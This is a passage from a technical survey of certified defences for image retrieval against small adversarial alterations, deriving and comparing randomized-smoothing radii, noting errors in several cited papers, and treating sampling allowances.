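of a whole cloud. Let F be the largest length an embedding can have, which is 1 for the encoders considered here. Each surplus then contributes a vector of length at most F times this share. In the worst case the two contributions add up, which gives

‖g(q + δ) − g(q)‖ ≤ 2F(2Φ(r/2σ) − 1).

With σ = 0.25 and an alteration of norm 0.1, the clouds of noisy copies around the original and altered images overlap by 84%, and the smoothed embedding moves by at most 0.32. This bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the dimension of the embedding.

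For small alterations the bound is nearly a straight line, with a slope of F√(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80F/σ. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) derives this slope directly for embeddings of length 1. The slope of g in a direction u is the average of h(x + z)(z·u), divided by σ². The factor z·u is the component of the noise along u, and its average absolute value is σ√(2/π) in any number of dimensions. Replacing it with the length of the whole noise vector would give a looser bound that grows with the number of pixels.

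Wu and colleagues also show that the overlap bound cannot be improved for encoders in general. In their example, each image is a single number, and the encoder returns F for positive numbers and −F for negative ones. For any pair of images x and −x, the distance between the smoothed embeddings equals the bound.

### The radius and its ceiling

The top result keeps the right label as long as the largest possible shift stays below d/2. Solving 2F(2Φ(r/2σ) − 1) < d/2 for r gives RetrievalGuard's certified radius:

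R = 2σΦ⁻¹(½ + d/(8F)).

In practice, the system replaces d with a lower bound computed from samples. The table gives the radius for several margins at F = 1, next to the radius derived from the slope alone.

| Margin d | Certified radius | Radius from the slope alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06σ | 0.06σ |
| 0.4 | 0.25σ | 0.25σ |
| 1.0 | 0.64σ | 0.63σ |
| 1.5 | 0.98σ | 0.94σ |
| 2.0 | 1.35σ | 1.25σ |

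The allowed shift is at most F, and within that range the overlap bound enlarges the radius by no more than 8% compared with the straight line. Wu and colleagues prefer the overlap bound because the straight line bounds the shift much more loosely for large alterations, but a certificate never uses the bound for alterations that large.

The last row also gives the largest radius the method can certify. All smoothed embeddings lie within distance F of the origin, so no two are more than 2F apart, and the margin cannot exceed 2F. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 0.674, RetrievalGuard cannot certify any query beyond a radius of about 1.35σ. At σ = 1, this is smaller than the one-step changes that defeated the place-recognition systems, which had a norm of about 1.5. Certifying a query against such a change would require a noise level above 1.13, even with the largest possible margin.

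No encoder can achieve a perfect margin. For g(q) to have the full length F, every noisy copy of the query would need the same embedding. Gaussian noise can turn any image into any other, even if the probability is tiny, so the encoder would have to return that embedding for practically all images, whether they show a chair or a lamp. More realistically, if two noisy copies of the same image have an average cosine similarity of 0.5, every smoothed embedding has a length of about 0.71, so no margin can exceed 1.41 and no radius can exceed 0.92σ. Raising σ increases the first factor in the formula, but it also makes the copies' embeddings less similar, which shortens the smoothed embedding.

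The pairwise radius for smoothed distances, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s2) − Φ⁻¹(s1)), is 2.33σ when s1 = 0.01 and s2 = 0.99, and it grows without limit as s1 approaches 0 and s2 approaches 1. It follows from the lemma for averaged scores, which shows that an average can change only slowly when it is close to its extreme value. The overlap bound, by contrast, allows the same shift wherever the smoothed embedding lies.

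The theorem covers only altered queries, but averaging the gallery embeddings as well also protects against altered gallery images. An alteration of norm r to a gallery image moves its smoothed embedding by no more than the same bound. If an attacker alters every gallery image but not the query, wrong images can move closer, and right ones farther away, by at most that amount, so the condition and the radius stay the same. A smoothed-distance system, by contrast, needs a separate version for each kind of attack. For the chair, with a margin of 0.4, the radius is 0.25σ whether the attacker alters the query or the gallery. If the attacker alters both, the guarantee holds only if each embedding moves by less than d/4, and the radius falls to about 0.13σ. A seller who can alter only one photograph has to close the whole margin with it, which takes an alteration of at least 0.51σ.

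### The plane between two reference points

Half the margin is a cautious limit, because it allows for the query's embedding moving straight towards the lamp and straight away from the chair at the same time. That is possible only if the embedding lies on the line between them. Otherwise the two directions differ, and a single shift cannot follow both.

Pautov and colleagues use the exact condition. They study few-shot learning, in which a classifier has only a handful of labelled examples of each class. It averages the embeddings of these examples into one prototype per class and gives a new image the label of the nearest prototype. For two prototypes a and b, the points equally far from both form a plane, and the label can change only when g(q) crosses it. If a is the nearer prototype, the distance from g(q) to the plane is

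γ = (‖g(q) − b‖² − ‖g(q) − a‖²) / (2‖b − a‖).

The same test applies to a search if a and b are the embeddings of a right and a wrong gallery image. Factoring the numerator shows that the distance to the plane is half the margin (the difference between the distances to a and b), multiplied by the sum of those distances and divided by ‖b − a‖. By the triangle inequality the sum is at least ‖b − a‖, so the distance to the plane is never less than half the margin. If the chair at 0.5 and the lamp at 0.9 lie 0.8 apart, the distance to the plane is (0.81 − 0.25)/1.6 = 0.35, compared with 0.2 for half the margin, and the radius rises from 0.25σ to 0.44σ.

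Pautov and colleagues print the formula with ‖b − a‖ squared in the denominator, both in the theorem and in the algorithm, but the preceding line of their proof leads to the unsquared form. The squared form overestimates the distance, and therefore the guaranteed radius, when the reference points are less than 1 apart. When they are further apart, it only makes the radius smaller than necessary.

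Their algorithm also checks only the two nearest prototypes, which is not enough. Suppose the right image lies at 0.5 from the query, one rival lies at 0.6 in exactly the same direction, and another lies at 0.7 in the opposite direction. The plane between the right image and the nearer rival is 0.55 away, because the query's embedding has to move past the right image before the order changes. The plane for the more distant rival is only 0.10 away, so a certificate based on the nearer rival would overstate the allowed shift more than fivefold. The certificate must use the smallest plane distance over all rivals. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026), which certifies the best-matching caption for an image, correctly takes the worst case over every competing caption.

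One can find the smallest plane distance without computing the plane for every wrong image. Each plane distance is at least half the difference between the query's distances to the wrong image and the right image. One can therefore go through the wrong images from nearest to farthest from the query and stop once half that difference exceeds the smallest plane distance found so far. In the example, no wrong image farther than 0.7 from the query can lower the limit of 0.10. If the gallery holds several right images, one can pair each wrong image with the right image that gives the greatest plane distance, because a wrong image cannot come first while any right image is ahead of it.

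The plane test does not by itself remove the ceiling. If the two gallery embeddings have the same length, the plane passes through the origin, no smoothed embedding can be further than F from it, and the overlap bound again stops at 1.35σ. But the test does reduce the comparison to one number, the position of g(q) along the direction u that points from the wrong embedding to the right one. This position is the average of h(q + z)·u over the noise, and each value in the average lies between −F and F. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is a score to which the lemma applies. If p is the position of g(q) along u and m is the position of the plane, the order is safe below

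R = σ[Φ⁻¹(½ + p/(2F)) − Φ⁻¹(½ + m/(2F))].

This radius equals the one from the overlap bound when the smoothed embedding and the plane lie symmetrically on either side of the origin, and is larger in every other position. For the chair and the lamp, with gallery embeddings of equal length and F = 1, p is 0.35 and m is 0, and the radius is 0.45σ instead of 0.44σ. At p = 0.9 it is 1.64σ instead of 1.20σ, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The ceiling therefore comes from RetrievalGuard's proof, and a system that averages embeddings could avoid it without taking more samples. When margins are as small as in the example, almost all of the gain comes from the plane.

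### A query with a text instruction

Composed image retrieval takes a picture and a short instruction, such as a photograph of a chair and the words "the same, but in red leather". Encoders such as CLIP place images and texts in one embedding space, so a system can add the two embeddings and search with the sum. *Optimizing Certified Radius of Zero-shot Composed Image Retrieval via Text Guidance* (2026) adapts RetrievalGuard to this task. The system averages the image's embedding over noise to get g(q), adds the text embedding w, and ranks the gallery by cosine similarity to g(q) + w. The gallery embeddings are not averaged over noise and have length 1.

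Let t be the embedding of the image the user wants and c that of a competitor. The target ranks ahead of the competitor if (g(q) + w)·(t − c) is positive. Twice this quantity splits into two parts:

image term = ‖g(q) − c‖² − ‖g(q) − t‖²

text term = ‖w − c‖² − ‖w − t‖².

An attacker who alters only the photograph can lower the image term, but the text term stays fixed. If the words fit the target better than the competitor, the text term is positive, and the attacker must make the image term negative enough to outweigh it. The target can therefore still rank above the competitor even when the altered photograph resembles the competitor more.

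The paper's certificate allows the image's smoothed embedding to shift by half the image margin, ½(‖g(q) − c‖ − ‖g(q) − t‖), plus one eighth of the text term. The factor of one eighth is a worst-case estimate, because the proof divides the text term by twice the sum of the distances from the attacked embedding to c and t. These distances are unknown in advance, but each is at most 2, so the divisor is at most 8. The paper states the resulting inequality backwards, but the proof needs the correct direction. The estimate works only when the text term is positive, and the paper sets other cases aside on the ground that the text then contributes nothing to the retrieval.

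The plane test gives a stronger certificate and needs no such condition. A shift of length s in the image's embedding changes the sum of the two terms by at most 2s‖t − c‖, so the target stays ahead as long as

s < (image term + text term) / (2‖t − c‖).

Geometrically, the text moves the plane between target and competitor away from the query. Because ‖t − c‖ is at most 2, each unit of the text term adds at least a quarter to the allowed shift, twice as much as in the paper's certificate. The test also works with a negative text term if the image term outweighs it.

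Suppose the image's smoothed embedding is 0.8 from the target and 0.9 from the competitor, the text's embedding is 1.2 from the target and 1.3 from the competitor, and the two gallery embeddings are 0.6 apart. The image term is 0.17 and the text term is 0.25. The radii in the table use the overlap bound with F = 1.

| Test | Allowed shift | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Half the image margin, no text | 0.05 | 0.06σ |
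| Half the image margin plus an eighth of the text term | 0.08 | 0.10σ |
| Plane, no text | 0.14 | 0.18σ |
| Plane, with the text | 0.35 | 0.44σ |

The text makes a difference in both versions, but using half the margin discards most of that difference. As before, guaranteeing first place requires taking the smallest value over all competitors. The guarantee also holds only if the attacker cannot change the text, and someone who can intercept the photograph on its way to the search may be able to do that too.

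### Noise chosen for each image

The composed-retrieval paper also reports a much tighter bound on the embedding's shift than RetrievalGuard's at the same settings. The one-dimensional encoder described above, which returns F or −F, rules out any smaller bound that depends only on F, σ and the size of the alteration. A tighter bound must use more information about the encoder or a different kind of averaging.

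The system changes the averaging by optimising the noise for each query. It starts with a correction of zero. For each of n samples, it adds the correction and fresh Gaussian noise to the photograph and encodes the result. It then computes the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of a loss that compares this embedding with the text's, and moves the correction one step to lower the loss. It uses the final correction, ε*(q), to compute the smoothed embedding and the radius. The noise then no longer has a mean of zero. If the system averages over noise centred on the correction, its smoothed embedding is g(q + ε*(q)) instead of g(q).

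A nonzero mean does no harm if it is the same for every image. Two clouds that have both moved by the same vector overlap exactly as much as before, and every step of the proof still holds. Here, however, the correction depends on the photograph, and an attacked photograph receives a different one. The centres of the two clouds are then

‖δ + ε*(q + δ) − ε*(q)‖

apart instead of ‖δ‖, and the overlap bound holds only for this larger or smaller distance. Suppose the computed radius is 0.2 and an attacker makes an alteration of norm 0.1, which looks safe. If the correction moves by 0.15 in the same direction, the centres are 0.25 apart and the guarantee no longer applies.

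The derivation of the optimised noise does not bound this movement, and there is little reason to expect it to be small, because the correction comes from gradients of the undefended encoder, which can change abruptly with the image. The stated radius is therefore valid for a system that keeps using the correction computed from the clean photograph. It is unproven for a deployed search, which computes the correction from the possibly altered photograph it receives.

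The same gap has appeared in work on classifiers. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that earlier methods with a separate noise level for each image lacked formal guarantees. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) states that a guarantee requires the clean and altered images to go through the same smoothed classifier with the same noise distribution. There are still good reasons to tailor the noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes an argument by Anderson and Sojoudi that noise suited to the distribution of real images has to depend on the input and have a nonzero mean.

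Varying the noise level is harder to justify than shifting the mean. At σ = 0.25, the norm of the noise on a 224 × 224 colour image is about 97 and varies between samples by only about 0.18. Raising σ by one per cent moves the typical norm by almost 1, so the two noise distributions barely overlap even if they have the same centre. When only the mean shifts, the overlap depends on the distance between the centres, whatever the number of pixels. Súkeník and colleagues prove that the noise level may change only very slowly from one image to the next, and even more slowly as the number of dimensions grows. They built a method that respects this limit, but *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) notes that the benefit of adapting the noise level is then quite limited.

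Bounding the correction's size, or how much it changes with the image, could therefore repair the composed-retrieval certificate. If the correction's norm never exceeds B, the centres are at most ‖δ‖ + 2B apart, and subtracting 2B from the computed radius makes the guarantee valid. Because the radii are small, this is practical only for tiny corrections. If the correction moves at most M times as far as the image does, dividing the radius by 1 + M is enough, but for an ordinary network M is unknown and probably large.

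*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) restricts a classifier's noise level to a finite set of values and proves that the usual certificate holds if the chosen value is constant throughout the certified region. The method certifies both the choice of noise level and the label, and its error bound covers a failure of either certificate. A composed search could similarly use a smoothed classifier to choose from a short list of corrections, then report the smaller of the radius for that choice and the radius for the ranking.

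The simplest repair is to compute the correction from the text, which the attacker leaves alone, and a fixed set of training photographs. The correction is then the same for the clean and the altered image. It would fit the individual photograph less closely, but the noise would again follow one fixed Gaussian for each instruction, and the full radius would hold.

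## Cosine similarity, match votes and how the radii compare

Many image searches rank the gallery by cosine similarity instead of distance. For embeddings of length 1, this is the inner product h(q)·h(c), which ranges from −1 for opposite embeddings to 1 for identical ones. In an undefended search the choice makes no difference, because ‖h(q) − h(c)‖² = 2 − 2h(q)·h(c), so the nearest gallery image is also the most similar one. In a smoothed search the choice matters, because with cosine similarity, averaging the scores is the same method as averaging the embeddings.

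### When the two averages coincide

Suppose the noise goes on the query only, so that each gallery embedding h(c) is a fixed vector. Then

average of h(q + z)·h(c) = g(q)·h(c).

An inner product with a fixed vector is a weighted sum of coordinates, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The system therefore gets the same result whether it averages the similarities of the noisy copies or averages their embeddings and measures the similarity once.

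Ranking by g(q)·h(c), by the cosine similarity between g(q) and h(c), or by distance from g(q) gives the same order. Cosine similarity only divides every score by ‖g(q)‖, and distance decreases as g(q)·h(c) increases because ‖g(q) − h(c)‖² = ‖g(q)‖² + 1 − 2g(q)·h(c). A certificate for any one of these rankings therefore holds for the others.

Plain Euclidean distance breaks the equality because it involves a square root. The average squared distance is 2 − 2g(q)·h(c), which still ranks the gallery in the same order, but the average of square roots is not the square root of the average. Suppose gallery image A has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with every noisy copy, while image B has a similarity of 1 with half of the copies and −0.1 with the other half. The average similarities are 0.5 for A and 0.45 for B, so A ranks first by similarity. The distance is always 1 for A and either 0 or 1.48 for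 B, which gives smoothed distances of 0.50 and 0.37, so B ranks first by distance. The square root is steepest near zero, so averaging distances favours an image that matches some copies exactly, even if it matches the others badly. Pautov and colleagues had the same problem with their estimates, because a confidence interval built from sampled distances covers the average distance, not the distance from the average embedding.

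Whether the rankings match also depends on the gallery embeddings having equal length. In the version against candidate attacks, the noise is added to the gallery images, the average similarity is h(q)·g(c), and the lengths ‖g(c)‖ differ. Suppose gallery image A has a smoothed embedding of length 0.5 that points in the same direction as the query's embedding, and gallery image B has one of length 0.9 with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the query's. B ranks first by average similarity (0.63 against 0.50 for A), but A ranks first by distance from the query (0.50 against 0.74 for B). A system like RetrievalGuard, which averages the gallery embeddings and then searches by distance, can therefore rank images differently from one that averages cosine scores.

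The lemma for averaged scores requires scores between 0 and 1, so one rescales cosine similarity to ½(1 + cosine). Two gallery images with average rescaled scores s1 > s2 keep their order under any perturbation with ℓ2 norm below (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s1) − Φ⁻¹(s2)). *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, gives the classifier's radius in the same form, using averaged class scores instead of vote shares.

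### A certificate tied to the clean embedding

In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia and colleagues first certify the embedding and only then turn to the ranking. They compare each noisy copy with the embedding of the clean image itself, and define the Gaussian robustness score

Ŝ(q) = ½(1 + average of h(q + z)·h(q)) = ½(1 + g(q)·h(q)).

The score is 1 if noise never changes the embedding, and 0.95 if the noisy copies have an average cosine similarity of 0.9 with the clean embedding. Since h(q) is a fixed vector, the lemma applies. For every altered image q′ within a distance r of q,

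cos(g(q′), h(q)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(q)) − r/σ) − 1.

The lemma gives this lower bound for the inner product g(q′)·h(q). Dividing that product by the length of g(q′), which is at most 1, gives the cosine and cannot reduce a positive value. The theorem therefore requires r < σΦ⁻¹(Ŝ(q)), which keeps the bound positive. With Ŝ(q) = 0.95, an alteration of norm 0.5σ leaves a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, and the similarity stays above 0.5 up to a norm of 0.97σ.

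To get from there to first place in the ranking, let t be the embedding of the gallery image that ranks first for h(q), and c that of a competitor. The vectors equally similar to both form a plane through the origin, at right angles to t − c. Among the vectors of length 1 on this plane, the one most similar to h(q) is the projection of h(q) onto the plane, stretched to length 1. Its cosine similarity with h(q) is

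γ = √(1 − (h(q)·t − h(q)·c)² / (2(1 − t·c))).

The fraction is the squared distance from h(q) to the plane. As long as the attacked embedding has a similarity above γ with h(q), it cannot have reached the plane, and t stays ahead of c. Taking the largest γ over all competitors and solving for r gives the radius for first place:

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ(q)) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2)).

The threshold γ is often high. If the clean similarities are 0.8 and 0.4 and t·c = 0.3, γ is 0.94, so there is no radius unless the noisy copies' average similarity to the clean embedding is above 0.94. If the competitor's clean similarity were 0 instead of 0.4, γ would be 0.74. Xia and colleagues train extra network modules to raise the robustness score. This score depends only on the query and the encoder. The gallery affects only γ, which the system can calculate from stored embeddings, so one average per query is enough for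 a gallery of any size, even if the gallery changes later.

This certificate guarantees that the smoothed search, given the attacked image, returns the result that the original encoder without noise gives for the clean image. The certificates for smoothed distances and smoothed embeddings compare the smoothed search only with itself, so they can certify an answer that smoothing has already changed. The tie to the original results is useful for someone adding smoothing to a search that already works well. However, setting r to zero in the theorem shows that a query gets no certificate if the smoothed and original searches disagree on it. Even when they agree, the noise uses up part of the distance from h(q) that the theorem allows, so the smoothed embedding may lie well on the right side of the plane and still be too far from h(q) to certify.

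The tie also holds only for the image used to compute the certificate. A deployed search receives the image after any alteration. If it computes a radius R from that image, every image within R, including the unknown original, has the same top result in the smoothed search. The certificate doesn't determine what the unsmoothed search would have returned for the original, because h can change abruptly between the two images.

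Xia and colleagues also bound the similarity to a single gallery image. If the clean embedding is at an angle α from the gallery image, and the attacked embedding is at most Δ from the clean one, then the attacked embedding is at most α + Δ from the gallery image. This bound is useful for checking that one image remains similar enough, but poor for comparing two. Suppose the certified cosine is 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees. The clean similarity of 0.8 could then fall to 0.57, and the one of 0.4 could rise to 0.67. These ranges overlap, even though the order is safe because 0.95 exceeds the threshold of 0.94. The separate bounds are too conservative for the same reason that half the margin is.

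### A vote on each match

A system can also record only whether each noisy copy matches a given gallery image, meaning that their similarity is at least a fixed threshold τ. If a share p of the copies match, the majority vote remains "match" for every alteration smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the classifier's one-sided radius. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, applied the same yes-or-no test to transcripts, with a threshold on the word error rate.

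*Double Down on Defense* presents DualShield, a system for perceptual hashes. A platform stores the hash of a published picture to recognise later uploads of it, including ones altered to escape detection. In the tests, two images match if their hashes differ in at most 20% of the bits. DualShield adds independent noise to both the stored picture and the upload and takes a majority vote over the comparisons. For the proof, Sun and colleagues join the pixel values of the two images into one vector. An attacker who changes only the upload shifts this vector by exactly the norm of the alteration, so the usual radius applies. They claim the guarantee only for altered uploads, but the theorem covers any shift of the joint vector. If an attacker changed the stored picture by r1 and the upload by r2, the images would still match as long as √(r1² + r2²) stayed below the radius.

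DualShield's second part alters each picture slightly before publication to make its later matches more stable. Sun and colleagues certified 300 matching pairs for each of eight hashes, with σ = 0.10 and 5,000 noisy comparisons per pair. The average radius was 0.252 with the vote alone and 0.299 with both parts. Seven of the eight hashes had exactly the same average, 0.2993, because the number of comparisons limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 5,000 match, one can conclude only that p is at least 0.99862, at a failure probability of 0.001, which gives a radius of 0.10 × Φ⁻¹(0.99862) = 0.2993. The true radii may be larger, so the equal averages don't mean that the hashes are equally robust.

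One of the seven, C-PDQ, also returned a match for all 2,000 unrelated pairs tested, with or without DualShield. A system that always returns a match gets the largest possible radius, so a certificate for matches is of little use without the false-match rate.

An averaged score can also certify a threshold. By the lemma, the average cosine stays above τ for alterations smaller than σ(Φ⁻¹(s) − Φ⁻¹((1 + τ)/2)), where s is the rescaled average. For an average cosine of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.6, this radius is 0.44σ. The vote's radius can be much larger or smaller for the same average. If 99% of the copies reach the threshold, it is 2.33σ. If 60% of the copies have a cosine of 0.97 and the rest 0.55, the average is still about 0.8, but the vote's radius is only 0.25σ. The vote's radius grows with the share of copies that reach the threshold, however narrowly they reach it.

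### Votes spread over a large gallery

Match votes are counted separately for each gallery image, so near-duplicates do not lower each other's shares. However, the result is an unordered set of matches, which may be large if the gallery is large. Sorting by share of votes gives an order, and the pairwise radius applies to these shares because each is an average of zeros and ones. But images well above the threshold will all have shares near 1, and sampling cannot separate them.

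When similar images split a vote on first place and none wins more than half of the noisy copies, only the two-sided radius applies. It is 0.14σ if the leading image wins 2% of the copies and the runner-up wins 1%, but only 0.01σ if the runner-up wins 1.9%. Telling 2% from 1.9% takes a great many noisy copies.

One can avoid the dilution by voting separately on each pair of gallery images, asking which of the two is more similar to the noisy copy. If image A wins a share p of the votes against image B, it keeps its majority under any change to the query smaller than the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), whatever else is in the gallery. An image that wins against every other image stays first under any change smaller than the smallest of its radii. Two near-duplicates still split their votes almost evenly, but if it doesn't matter which right image comes first, one can compare only right images with wrong ones.

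Pair votes do not always produce a ranking. Suppose a third of the noisy copies rank three images in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. Each result has a certified radius of 0.43σ, but no image ranks first. Averaged scores avoid this problem because each image gets a single number, so the images can always be put in order, apart from ties.

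### One query under each certificate

An invented example shows how much the choice of certificate matters. Its figures are calculated from the formulas, not taken from any of the papers. Let the smoothed embedding g have length 0.9. Its average cosine similarity is 0.8 with the correct gallery image a and 0.4 with the only rival, b. Both gallery embeddings have length 1, and a·b = 0.3.

The distances from g to the two images are 0.458 and 1.005, so the margin is 0.547. Wu and colleagues' radius, which uses half the margin, is 2σΦ⁻¹(½ + 0.547/8) = 0.34σ. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the two scores are 0.9 and 0.7, so the pairwise radius is σ(1.282 − 0.524)/2 = 0.38σ. The plane equally far from a and b is 0.4/√1.4 = 0.338 from g. By the overlap bound, g can move that far only if the image changes by at least 0.43σ. Applying the lemma to the projection of g onto the direction of a − b gives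 a radius of σΦ⁻¹(½ + 0.338/2) = 0.44σ.

Feature-Space Smoothing also requires the clean embedding. Suppose it points in the same direction as g. Its similarities with a and b are then 0.889 and 0.444, which gives γ = 0.927. The noisy copies have an average similarity of only 0.9 with the clean embedding, which is below γ, so the method certifies nothing.

The last column repeats the calculation for copies that agree more closely, where g has the same direction but a length of 0.99. The average similarities rise to 0.88 and 0.44.

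| Certificate | Radius at ‖g‖ = 0.9 | Radius at ‖g‖ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the margin | 0.34σ | 0.37σ |
| Pair of averaged scores | 0.38σ | 0.49σ |
| Equidistant plane with the overlap bound | 0.43σ | 0.47σ |
| Lemma applied to the projection | 0.44σ | 0.48σ |
| Feature-Space Smoothing | none | 0.78σ |

Half the margin ranks last of the first four in both columns. The pair of scores also combines two separate worst cases, but it benefits when a score is close to 1, which puts it slightly ahead of the projection in the second column. Feature-Space Smoothing benefits most because it measures similarity to the query's own clean embedding, and that similarity approaches 1 whenever the noisy copies agree, wherever the gallery images lie. In this example, Feature-Space Smoothing overtakes the projection once ‖g‖ exceeds about 0.98.

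All five certificates apply to the same ranking by g(q)·h(c). A system can therefore calculate all of them from one set of noisy copies and report the largest radius, provided the failure probability covers all the estimates.

The projection certificate comes from speaker recognition, where a system compares the embedding of a voice recording with one reference vector per enrolled speaker. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, proved it for reference vectors of length 1. They reported a marginal improvement over Pautov and colleagues' certificate, which combines the equidistant plane with a fixed limit on the slope of g. Part of that improvement may be an artefact, because their comparison uses the older formula with its misprinted denominator. In the invented case, where a and b are 1.18 apart, the misprint lowers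 the older radius from 0.42σ to 0.36σ.

Korzh and colleagues also check only the two nearest references, which can overstate the radius even when all references have equal length. Suppose the average similarities with three references are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the first reference has an inner product of 0.9 with the second and 0 with the third. The second is the nearest rival and gives a radius of 0.28σ. The third gives only 0.18σ because it lies in a very different direction from the first, so a shift in the embedding changes the difference between their scores faster.

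The invented case does not determine a radius for the vote, because different sets of noisy copies can have the same averages. Suppose the projections of the individual copies onto the direction of a − b follow a normal distribution with mean 0.338 and standard deviation 0.2. Then 95.4% of the copies prefer a to b, and the pair vote has a radius of 1.69σ, almost four times the projection certificate's radius. Korzh and colleagues also found that a vote among the enrolled speakers gave larger radii than their own method.

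The larger radius comes from the spread of the copies, though, and a system can use it without voting. Kumar and colleagues' method, which bounds the share of copies above each threshold separately, also works on the projections. If the projections form a bell curve, an alteration of norm r can at worst shift the whole curve down by 0.2r/σ. In that worst case, the average projection reaches zero at the same 1.69σ, and the search keeps its averaged scores and consistent ranking.

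## Estimating the averages from noisy samples

Every radius so far depends on an average over all possible noise. A real system can only average over a finite number n of noisy copies, so it shrinks the radius to allow for sampling error. The guarantee is then probabilistic, and with a failure probability α = 0.01, sampling error produces a false guarantee in at most 1% of runs.

### From noisy copies to a radius

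For smoothed distances and a query attack, the procedure has six steps.

1. Choose σ, n and α before drawing any samples.
2. Draw n independent noise images with standard deviation σ and add each one to the query.
3. Encode the n noisy copies.
4. For each gallery image c, average half the distance between h(c) and the embeddings of the copies. Call the result ŝ(c).
5. Compute an error allowance t such that, with probability at least 1 − α, every true smoothed distance lies within t of its estimate.
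6. To certify that image a stays ahead of image b, replace ŝ(a) by ŝ(a) + t and ŝ(b) by ŝ(b) − t. If the corrected distance of a is still the smaller one, put both corrected distances into the pairwise radius formula. Otherwise abstain.

A system that averages embeddings follows the same steps, except that it averages vectors in step 4 and subtracts the allowance from the margin. A system that abstains gives no guarantee, but it can still show the results in their estimated order.

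The noise must be sampled afresh for every query because the error bounds apply to an image fixed before the sampling. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could look for an image whose noisy copies give a misleading average.

### An allowance for every distance in the gallery

Kakizaki and colleagues derive the allowance from Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent values all lie between 0 and 1, their average misses its true mean by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²), whatever the distribution of the values. A gallery of |C| images offers |C| chances of such a miss, and the probability of at least one is at most the sum, 2|C|e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to α and solving for t gives

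t = √(ln(2|C|/α) / (2n)).

Adding up the probabilities does not require the estimates to be independent, so the same noisy copies of the query can be used for the whole gallery. With n = 100,000, |C| = 1,000 and α = 0.01, the allowance is about 0.0078. If the estimated distances are 0.30 and 0.45, correcting them gives 0.308 and 0.442, which reduces the radius from 0.20σ to 0.18σ.

The size of the gallery has little effect on the allowance because it enters through a logarithm. For the 60,501 test images of Stanford Online Products, the allowance would be 0.0090. The number of copies matters more, and the system needs more of them when the distances are closer together. In a gallery of 1,000 images, it needs about 1,100 copies to separate 0.30 from 0.45 and about 244,000 to separate 0.30 from 0.31. In the second case, those copies establish only the current order and leave no radius.

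Sampling therefore leaves even the current rank of an image uncertain. Kakizaki and colleagues bound this rank by counting pairs again, treating one image as certainly ahead of another if its estimated distance is smaller by more than 2t. To test a rank tolerance, they compare the worst possible rank after an attack with the best possible rank before it, and the best possible rank after the attack with the worst possible rank before it. These results hold together with probability 1 − α because they all follow from every estimate being within t of the true distance.

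The radius applies to an ideal search that knows the exact averages. A deployed search must estimate them again from the image it receives. An alteration just inside the radius can leave the two true distances almost equal, so sampling error could reverse their order. Requiring the true distances to stay at least 2t apart after the alteration guarantees the displayed order as well, though each new estimate adds a probability of failure. In the example, this requirement lowers the radius from 0.18σ to 0.16σ.

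### Allowances that use the spread

Like the radii based on averages alone, Hoeffding's inequality ignores how much the values vary between noisy copies. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, recommends the empirical Bernstein inequality for continuous scores, which measures the variance V of the sampled values and uses it in the allowance:

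t = √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Here δ is the chance of an error in one direction for one image, so a two-sided bound for the whole gallery needs δ = α/(2|C|). Liang prints ln(1/δ) instead of the usual ln(2/δ), which makes the allowance slightly too small. The 2 is needed because the variance estimate can also be wrong.

The table shows the results of both inequalities for distances of 0.30 and 0.45 in a gallery of 1,000 images, with α = 0.01 and a variance of 0.01 for each distance. If the averages were known exactly, the radius would be 0.20σ.

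| Noisy copies | Hoeffding allowance | Radius | Bernstein allowance | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.078 | none | 0.046 | 0.08σ |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.13σ | 0.0081 | 0.18σ |
| 100,000 | 0.0078 | 0.18σ | 0.0019 | 0.19σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0025 | 0.19σ | 0.0005 | 0.20σ |

In this example, 10,000 copies with the Bernstein allowance give about the same radius as 100,000 with Hoeffding's. When the variance is close to its maximum of 0.25, the Bernstein allowance is slightly larger than Hoeffding's.

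For query attacks, a system can also estimate the difference between two distances directly, since both come from the same noisy copies. Liang does this for class scores by subtracting the best competing score from the top score in each copy and bounding the average of the results. For two gallery embeddings that are 1 apart (D = 0.5), the average difference needs a single Hoeffding allowance of 0.0078, whereas two distances estimated separately need 0.0078 each. The radius that treats the difference as one score falls from 0.39σ to 0.36σ. The allowance covers |C| comparisons, which is the correct number if one fixes in advance which image to compare with the others.

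### The error of an averaged embedding

RetrievalGuard averages vectors, so its sampling error is the length of the vector ĝ(x) − g(x), where ĝ is the average over n copies. Bounding each of the k coordinates with Hoeffding's inequality and combining the results would give an error bound that grows with √k. For k = 128, n = 100,000 and an error probability of 0.0025, the bound would be 0.17, which is too large to be useful for typical margins.

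Wu and colleagues instead treat the embedding as a matrix with one column and apply a matrix version of the Chernoff bound, which limits the length of the error directly:

P(‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖ > ε) ≤ (k + 1) e^(−3ε²n/(8F²)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to an error probability α′ gives

ε = F√(8 ln((k + 1)/α′) / (3n)).

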